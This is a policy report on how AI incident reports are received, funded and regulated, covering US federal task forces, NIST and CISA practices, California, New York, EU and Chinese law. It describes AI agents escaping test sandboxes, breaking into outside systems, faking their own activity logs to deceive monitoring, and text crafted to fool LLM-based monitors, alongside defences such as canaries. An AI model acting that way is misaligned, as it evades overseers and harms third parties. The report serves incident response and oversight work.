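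With publicly appropriated funding, the office doesn't depend on the companies it receives reports about, and a police department can use it without paying. But legislators can forget about a service that works. Connell said ASRS had been "flat-funded since 1997" while reports reached record levels. She retired in early 2018, so the freeze had lasted much, and possibly all, of two decades. CISA's contract lapsed in 2025, which was a more sudden version of the same problem.

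Fees from developers could grow with the industry, and the companies whose systems create the risk would pay them. If five developers split the hub's estimated budget equally, each would pay $2–5 million. The fee should depend on a company's size, for instance its revenue, because charging for each report would discourage reporting. It should also be compulsory, because otherwise one of the five could withdraw a fifth of the budget after a bad test result. Paying doesn't have to bring influence or access, as the FAA has shown by funding ASRS for decades without seeing who reports to it.

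An industry membership scheme would be the quickest to start because it needs no new law. Members could share details that they wouldn't give a government. Aviation has a thriving version of this, and the FAA counts 262 operators with 767 reporting programmes, usually run in partnership with it and a labour organisation. But NASA warns that companies may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information in such closed systems, and that outsiders miss the warnings unless companies share them. In 1974, for example, TWA's pilots were outside United's programme. A maintainer of free software or a visa office would be outside a scheme for AI developers, though they are among the people who most need its warnings. A membership scheme would work better as a supplement to a public office than as its source of funding.

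### Whether the owner should grade its own tests

An owner that also runs the reporting office would be grading its own work on three of the six links in a test, because the office opens the report, assesses it and may decide what to stop. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, draws on aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Wei and Heim describe an incentive for regulators to avoid reports that reflect badly on them, and it would apply to test results too.

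There are practical arguments for letting the owner do some of the scoring. Its staff know the procedures, can start repairs the same day, and don't need an outsider's permission to look at secret records. This is reasonable for simple contact calls, because a time stamp leaves little room for generous scoring, and an outsider could recheck a random sample. Deciding whether an analyst should have recognised a planted incident takes more judgement, so somebody from another institution should do it.

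Separating the evaluator from the owner is not enough if the owner still does the hiring, because it can pick a sympathetic evaluator or narrow the questions. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, proposing a neutral body that would assign auditors to audits. An incident network could use the same method. The owner would pay into a fund, and someone else would choose the evaluator and decide when to replace it.

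If a regulator owns the network, developers will also worry that they could be fined for missing a planted incident. They might then agree only to easy tests, or teach their staff to spot the planted cases. To avoid this, the regulator could adapt the FAA's bargain with pilots and promise not to penalise a company for missing a planted incident, provided that the company repairs the fault by the agreed deadline. A real incident discovered during the test would not be protected, just as accidents are not protected under ASRS.

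## Who receives AI incident reports in the US federal government

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration began assigning the work of an AI incident network to several bodies. A White House task force demanded reports, a Pentagon official started designing the process for sending them, and three agencies published advice that directs different reports to different offices. By early December, no single body was clearly responsible for the whole network.

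### The Super Intelligence Force and its demand

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. (His administration calls AI "super intelligence" and has ordered its agencies to do the same.) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump told the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It reports to him and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority or budget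 (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted real visa applications, the Force issued its first demand, which told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for ignoring it. A task force without statutory authority can't create a legal duty by announcing one. But the Force can still put pressure on developers who refuse, because its leaders run agencies that buy AI systems or investigate the companies that make them.

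It is also unclear when a report would be late. The reporting period could start when an engineer sees an odd log entry, or when the company has confirmed what the entry means. The Force's leaders have since warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the warning doesn't include a number of hours, so an evaluator can't use it to score whether a report was on time.

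On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period for making recommendations that ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

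Whoever designs a reporting process can influence who reads the reports and how much of them stays secret, so Michael's appointment matters even though it doesn't make the Pentagon the permanent owner. If nobody else reviews the design, it could have the weaknesses of a process owned by a defence body, especially civilians' reluctance to call that body.

### Reporting to people who can punish

The Force wants companies to report quickly, but some of the officials behind it can penalise them. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the Force was considering making incident reporting mandatory. *Trump's AI Liability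 Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety.

The Justice Department also has its own task force. A memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November, created it to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its main targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so it may have little interest in an accident during a test. But a cautious company lawyer would still notice that information given to the Force could quickly reach a prosecutor. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, one of the task force's leaders also wants to strengthen routine reporting on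 AI risks, which could give companies another office to deal with.

American aviation avoided this problem by having NASA receive reports that the FAA might otherwise have used against pilots. The Force has not announced a similar separation, but in November it moved from threats towards incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story in Arabic, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones.

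Other accounts describe different beneficiaries. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the liability relief is for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA reports in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* that officials met on 12 November and discussed how infrastructure operators could come forward without fear of legal consequences. On balance, the relief seems aimed mainly at victims. If so, it would have helped Hugging Face, which reported anyway, but would have given OpenAI no new reason to report its warning signs in May and June. The relief was also only a recommendation, and each regulator can decide whether to follow it.

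Another protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to lapse in December 2026. Companies had already worried about its uncertain future in 2025. Michael told the November meeting that he had made progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Companies deciding whether to trust those standards will want to know which legal protections will still exist when the reporting process starts.

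### The White House accord

In late September, Trump and AI companies signed a one-page accord on the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The original text had no penalties or timetable. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

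The signatories agreed to deadlines when they met the Force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House's list of dates has no date for a reporting process.

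iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) summarises the accord as four pledges: internal controls, internal teams, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee. None of these is a promise to tell a victim or a government about an incident. A company could keep all four and still report late.

The auditors could still improve detection. Kupor has suggested that they report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. Reporting to boards would make it harder for managers to ignore a bad result. But the company would choose and pay its own auditor, and the government would need to see the audit's evidence to verify compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December would also have only a month before the board's review. That is enough time to read the company's procedures but probably not to test them, because the six-month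 test in the earlier example would plant fewer than one incident per developer in a month.

### Ten practices for companies

On 16 October, the day after Michael received his assignment, three agencies published voluntary advice on incidents during AI training and evaluation. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the AI testing centre at NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute, wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. National Law Review sets out the ten practices, shortened here:

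1. Limit what agents can reach, and prepare ways to stop them.
2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond.
3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents.
5. Preserve and analyse evidence.
6. Shut down undesired activity.
7. Verify containment before restarting.
8. Tell the parties affected.
9. Tell the government.
10. Share information with the public.

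The second practice includes drills, a severity scale, independent auditors and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel would help someone who knows which developer's agent caused the problem, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which did not know. The advice is also addressed to the organisations that run agents, so a company could follow it and still hold drills that don't include the government office.

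#### Canaries

The third practice includes using canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. In the billing case, the company could have left a false password in the test copy and set an alarm to go off if anyone used it. If the agent had used that password, it would have set off the alarm at 2 a.m. A canary gives staff a clearer signal to respond to, whereas a planted incident tests whether they respond.

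How well canaries work depends on how many there are and how widely the agent searches. Suppose an agent finds ten passwords, two of them false, and tries them in random order. It has a 20 per cent chance of hitting a canary on its first try and about a 53 per cent chance within three tries, or 1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8). An agent that needs only one password would usually escape notice, and a capable agent might learn to recognise the false ones. The alarm also has to reach someone promptly, because an email that an engineer doesn't read until Wednesday would leave the 56-hour detection delay unchanged.

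#### Testing the monitors

Monitoring software for agents often uses a language model to read what the agent writes. The agencies therefore warn operators that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor, such as text that causes it to classify the activity as harmless. They advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses, and to keep agents away from the monitors and their logs. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also advise operators to use AI systems to attack control measures of any kind only where an attacker that strayed out of bounds could not harm critical systems. Agents in the British test runs reached real people, which shows why that condition is necessary.

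After an incident, operators should check that their repaired controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the record of what the agent did. This is a good retest for a known fault, but it gives only weak evidence about the monitor's overall miss rate, since the engineers have just adjusted the monitor for this incident. A better retest would add variations the engineers have not seen, such as the same login with more innocent-looking reasoning.

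#### Restarting, and who signs

The agencies advise operators to shut down affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and plan for monitor failures as well as misbehaving agents. Before a restart, staff should confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Operators should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

That last safeguard depends on what the leaders know. OpenAI's leaders could have signed off on the 7 July restart in good faith, because they did not know about the agents' message board. The rule would be stronger if the document they signed had to list every unresolved alert from the previous weeks, including those staff had explained away.

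#### Why a voluntary document may still bind

A law firm writing in the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Insurers may ask about them, and customers may write them into contracts. A developer without canaries might then have to explain why in court.

The same lawyers advise companies to structure incident investigations and after-action reports, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep documents out of a lawsuit. This is sensible advice for a client, but a company that shares a privileged report may lose the protection, so other organisations in a reporting network might never see it. Companies could reduce the conflict by keeping a factual timeline of alerts and decisions separate from their lawyers' assessment of blame.

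### Which office gets which report

The October practices name recipients for some reports, and the Force has separately demanded others. Together they produce the following map.

| Event | Who should hear of it | Is reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident covered by a reporting law | CISA, and law enforcement where the law requires it | Yes |
| Control incident | CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | No |
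| Near miss involving an agent's controls | The same two offices | No |
| Incident involving an AI developer's model | Federal officials, through the process that Michael is designing | The Force says so, but has named no penalty |
| Compromise of an outsider's system | The outsider, even if it was not the agent's final target | Not under the practices, but another law or a contract may require it |

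In the first two rows, the agencies define an ordinary cybersecurity incident as one whose target is a computer system or its information, and a control incident as one whose source is an AI system. Control incidents also include events outside cybersecurity, such as an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to an outsider. Anthropic's false murder tip fits the last example if it counts as "significant". This is an improvement on CISA's earlier playbook, under which such a case was hard to classify.

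Many events belong in both rows, so reports that need to be read together can go to different agencies. If the map had existed in July, Hugging Face would probably have reported a break-in to CISA or the police, and OpenAI could have reported escaped agents to CAISSI and the NSA. Each agency would have had part of the explanation, and they would have had to share information to match the reports.

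Four federal offices receive AI incident reports (CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the Force), so six pairs of offices might need to compare them. If one of the four received every report, as the Coast Guard's reporting centre does in its field, it would need only three connections to the others. Until AI has a similar central office, the simplest remedy is for a company to send the same report, with a common reference number, to every office that might need it and let the agencies decide which of them leads.

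The victim has less guidance than the developer, and may not know that an agent was involved. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body, as opposed to the continuing exchange of knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Many victims still have no designated body to notify.

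#### A named recipient may still be hard to reach

CISA missed warnings about a leak of its own cloud access keys in May 2026. Guillaume Valadon, a security researcher, had found the keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Valadon had written to the contractor and used a CISA reporting platform meant for flaws in other organisations' products. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when an investigative reporter asked about it.

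CISA later admitted that its channels "were not well defined". It also had no written plan for this kind of incident and had to write one during the response. Few victims of an AI agent would have Valadon's expertise, clear finding and motive to persist. CISA deserves credit for publishing the failure, and it now advises companies to separate such reports from ordinary customer support and acknowledge them within two or three business days, but that would be much too slow for an escaped agent.

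One case isn't enough to tell how often reports to CISA fail to reach the right people. But a test message sent through the same public channels in April could have revealed the fault without leaving any keys at risk.

### What NIST's workshop found

NIST held its workshop on AI incident management on 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and published the findings in November. More than 400 people took part, from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. The findings are participants' judgements rather than measurements, but several explain why existing procedures fit AI agents poorly.

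Ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and user accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, participants said these tools may miss an unauthorised action by an agent using its own valid account, or a hidden instruction that changes what the agent does. They also wanted records of the agent's reasoning, and warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. In the billing case, disconnecting the test machine would not have disabled the password the agent had already used on the supplier's server, so staff would have had to cancel that too.

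An AI system can behave differently when investigators run it again under similar conditions, so a failure to reproduce an incident doesn't show that the first report was wrong. The October practices partly address this problem by advising companies to preserve the model, its environment and time-stamped logs. Replaying a saved record through a monitor can still work when rerunning the agent doesn't, because the record stays the same.

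The records needed to investigate an incident may belong to another company. A customer might buy access to a model from a reseller, run it on a cloud provider's machines and use another company's tools, and each supplier may hold evidence the others need. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. They also recognised, MeriTalk reports, that the prompts and outputs investigators want to keep may contain private information. An office that asks companies to keep everything will have to decide who may read it and for how long.

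NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. The update may come in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and one for misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST also plans to set up a standing group of experts, who may hold workshops and tabletop exercises. None of this work has a deadline.

### Ownership and money after February

The federal government has given NIST and the Force overlapping jobs. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to bring AI into existing standards and response frameworks, as Raunak and Cihon explained at the workshop. That made NIST responsible for much of the method. Fifteen months later, the Force asked Michael, a Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. The two assignments can fit together if Michael adopts NIST's definitions and sends reports to CAISSI. They could also result in two forms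 with different deadlines and definitions of an incident.

The Force is a poor candidate for permanent owner because it has no budget and the president who created it could abolish it with another announcement. Its February recommendations could name CAISI, CISA or a defence office as the owner, or propose a new body. A useful recommendation would specify which of them is responsible if a report gets lost between two agencies.

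Funding is also unsettled. Unconfirmed reports put CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million and the UK AI Security Institute's at nearly $90 million, about six times as much. Both budgets cover model testing as well as incidents. Croxton and colleagues estimated that a voluntary reporting hub would cost $10–25 million a year, or two-thirds to five-thirds of CAISSI's reported budget. The ten duty officers in the earlier example would cost $2 million, or about 13 per cent of that budget. CAISSI could perhaps staff a phone line by cutting other work, but it probably could not build the whole hub without new money.

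The government also has not announced a live test of the new reporting arrangements. The exercises NIST has in mind are tabletops. At NIST's workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for American intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play about the failure of an invented AI system. Such a session could show Michael whether developers and agencies agree on who should receive a report. He could then have a developer send a report of one invented incident to CISA, CAISI and the NSA at the same unannounced time, without telling any of them that the others had it. Evaluators would record when each office opened the report and whether any two discovered that they were handling the same incident.

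This could happen before February, while the design is still easy to change. If the Force waits until it has chosen an owner, that owner may feel obliged to defend the process.

### What Congress may require

Congress could give a recipient the legal authority that the Force lacks, and two bills would each do a different part of this. In September Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies. The board would have no regulatory powers. It resembles the investigating agency that Dixon and Frase proposed, but it would probably be poorly suited to receiving urgent reports at night.

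A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon would be the obvious recipient, although Congress could choose another. A developer with no defence contracts would have no duty to report under the bill. The deadline looks achievable, since Anthropic took three days to notify two of the organisations its models had breached. But if the 72 hours run from discovery, the law would not shorten the delay in detecting incidents.

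The November 2026 elections improve the prospects for oversight more than for a new law. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that early counts gave Democrats at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, with two Senate and 25 House races undecided. Even if Democrats won all of those, they would hold 56 and 277 seats, short of the two-thirds of votes needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto (67 and 290 if every member votes). A compulsory reporting law would therefore need Trump's acceptance or many Republican votes. Trump might accept one, given Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting, but the administration has opposed broader AI regulation.

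Committees need only a majority to open inquiries and demand documents. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will investigate the AI companies. Hearings could establish who saw which warning in 2026, and perhaps embarrass companies into reporting sooner. They could also make companies more careful about what they write down. Any bill the old Congress leaves unfinished will lapse in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

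### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. According to a headline in iDNES.cz, the presidents also agreed that AI needs safeguards. That agreement doesn't settle who answers the channel, at what hours, or which incidents are serious enough to use it.

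The American players in RAND's games wanted a channel of this kind, but a government can only pass on what it knows. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government couldn't warn China's government until the developer had noticed the break-in and told a US official. In the 2026 cases with known dates, developers took between nine and about 150 days to notice, so a phone line answered within a minute would save almost no time.

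The channel might still work without good reporting at home. The Chinese company might detect the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did, and Beijing could then ask whether the agent was American. But the official in Washington would have to ask the developers, and one of them might sincerely say no, as OpenAI could have done in mid-July. Beijing couldn't tell an honest mistake from a lie, and if the developer discovered the truth a week later, Beijing would have less reason to believe Washington's next denial.

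The two governments could test this without revealing anything about their models. Each would send the other an invented description of a rogue agent, marked as an exercise, and ask whether the agent belonged to one of the other country's companies. The response time would include officials' calls to their own developers, and a quick reply made without calling anyone would count as a failure.

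## Laws that name a recipient: California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China

The Super Intelligence Force had no statute authorizing it to demand incident reports in October 2026. California already had a reporting law, SB 53, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents can also cover AI.

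### The terms compared

California's terms below come from the text of *SB 53* (2025). New York's definition and the EU's deadlines for high-risk systems come from Sidhu and colleagues, and New York's other terms come from its governor's December 2025 announcement. The row on general-purpose models uses the deadlines in the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, which is voluntary and explains how developers can meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. A dash means the term is missing.

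| Law | Who must report | What is reportable | Deadline and start of the clock | Recipient | Who may see the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | State officials, and federal ones if the state forwards it; exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
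| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | – | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, from learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
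| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, from awareness of the incident | National authorities, with an exception described below | National authorities and the European Commission | Set by each country |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set grade | 4 hours from discovery; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | – | Under existing cybersecurity law |

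CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 and New York's law as similar to California's SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 inspired both. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but makes no such provision for another state's rules. A developer covered by all three laws may therefore have to report the same incident to three offices.

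The federal option could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable under California law. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow a designated document but fails to meet it violates California law. The federal practices of October 2026 would probably need a firm deadline before they could qualify.

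### What California makes reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

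A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

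The first three kinds require that harm has already happened. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and it may have applied to the best-known incident of 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But Mission Local also reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. METR published that finding on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke.

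California's law excludes evaluations only from the fourth kind of incident, and only if they are designed to produce deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could still argue that the faked logs didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and might win. But the developer makes that judgement first, in private, and if it decides against reporting, Cal OES may never learn that there was a question about whether the incident was reportable.

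### How the Californian channel has worked

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal run by its cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and the public can both use it confidentially. This is an advantage over a channel open only to companies, because a victim such as Hugging Face could report an attack without knowing who was behind it. Under the statute, Cal OES must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. The statute sets no deadline for either review, so a developer's report could arrive on time and then wait for weeks.

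The public has no evidence yet that the channel works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said none of the leading companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether there was nothing to report, the definition was too narrow, or developers failed to report.

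The summary may not help to measure delays either. The portal has to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to collect the date the developer discovered the incident. Without that date, Cal OES can calculate the total delay between the incident and the report's arrival, but it can't separate the time taken to detect the incident from the time taken to report it, or check whether the developer met the 15-day limit. Adding the discovery date to the form would solve this, and Cal OES could probably do so without a new law.

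Developers may also hesitate to report borderline cases because California's Attorney General has a role in handling reports and is the only official who can sue a developer for breaking SB 53. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. NASA, by contrast, keeps pilots' reports away from the regulator that could punish them. Either the Attorney General or Cal OES may also forward a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The fine for not reporting does, however, give developers a reason to report.

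### The proposed repairs

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. The recommendations, released on 18 November, include broader reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The broader reporting matters more, because developers don't have to report most of the known cases from 2026, and a shorter deadline wouldn't change that.

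The recommendations would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately and that the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. This power would provide a legal basis for the last step in the chain, action by someone with authority. American players in RAND's exercises doubted that their government had such a basis.

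All of this depends on the legislature, whose members could introduce new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor, so Newsom can recommend the changes but may not be the one to sign them.

### New York's different clock

New York originally planned to tie reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the amended RAISE Act instead adopts California's definition. Developers therefore don't have to classify the same event under two definitions, but New York's law has the same gaps as California's. For example, the false murder tip in Philadelphia would be as hard to fit into New York's law as into California's.

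New York's 72-hour deadline can fall later than California's 15-day one. California counts from when a developer discovers the incident, while New York, according to the governor's description, counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A company that found suspicious records on 1 March and spent three weeks deciding what they meant could report on 25 March and be on time in New York, though a Californian official might consider the report nine days late.

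SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so the company could reply that it found only odd records on 1 March and didn't discover a critical safety incident until three weeks later. Either law would be clearer if the reporting period began when an employee first had reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable incident. Developers would then sometimes report events that turned out to be harmless, but SB 53 already allows them to amend a report, so they could file an incomplete one early and correct it later.

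### Two duties in the European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list. One serious injury is enough, without any finding that someone lost control of the model. But it mainly covers harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses.

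#### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Providers that haven't signed the Code still have the legal duty to report, but no fixed deadline.

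In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) call the Code's commitment on incidents the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on the subject. They also point to its premise that investigators can't reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards, so companies need to decide in advance what to record. Because the Code includes cybersecurity breaches, an attack like the one on Hugging Face comes closer to being reportable in Europe than it did in California. Mission Local cites a Reuters report of a European case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident.

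#### High-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in medical devices, hiring and the control of electricity supplies. They report to the national authority that supervises such products. Under Article 75(1a), a company that makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it reports to the AI Office instead.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, has made it unclear when companies must start reporting under Article 73. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The rules that determine which systems count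 as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk system, and therefore nothing to report under Article 73, until those rules apply.

The postponement also affects the Act's logging rules, which require records throughout a high-risk system's life and oblige companies to keep them for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify what to record about an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory, or the tasks it hands to other agents. They also warn that six months may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack. In the 2026 cases with known dates, the longest detection delay was about five months, so an investigator relying on the legal minimum would have had only a few weeks to spare.

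### China

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Ordinary network operators must report incidents above the lowest grade within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. The measures allow leniency for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which gives them a reason to report even when they may be at fault.

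The rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general, such as break-ins and leaks of personal data. They would plainly apply if an AI agent attacked a Chinese company, but probably not if an agent sent a false tip to the police. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI security among the risks to prepare for, but it mainly assigns work to officials and doesn't create a separate reporting channel for AI developers.

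Four hours is enough time to report an incident, but seldom enough to establish whose agent caused it. If a warning based on such a report comes through the new channel between Washington and Beijing, American officials should expect it to be early and incomplete.

### One injury and three reports

The following incident is invented. A Californian company develops a general-purpose model. A Swedish firm uses it to build an agent that controls a town's heating plant. On Monday 3 January 2028 the agent ignores a command to stop, overheats a pipe and severely burns an engineer. The plant's managers blame a faulty valve. On 13 March, 70 days later, the Californian company reads the agent's records while investigating something else, realises what happened and tells the Swedish firm the same day.

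If the laws are still as they stand in December 2026, the companies have these deadlines:

| Who reports | To whom | Why the injury counts | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Californian developer | Cal OES | Loss of control that caused bodily injury | 28 March |
| The Californian developer, if it has signed the Code | The EU's AI Office | Serious harm to a person's health | 28 March |
| The Swedish firm | The Swedish supervisory authority | Serious harm to a person's health | 28 March, or possibly 18 January |

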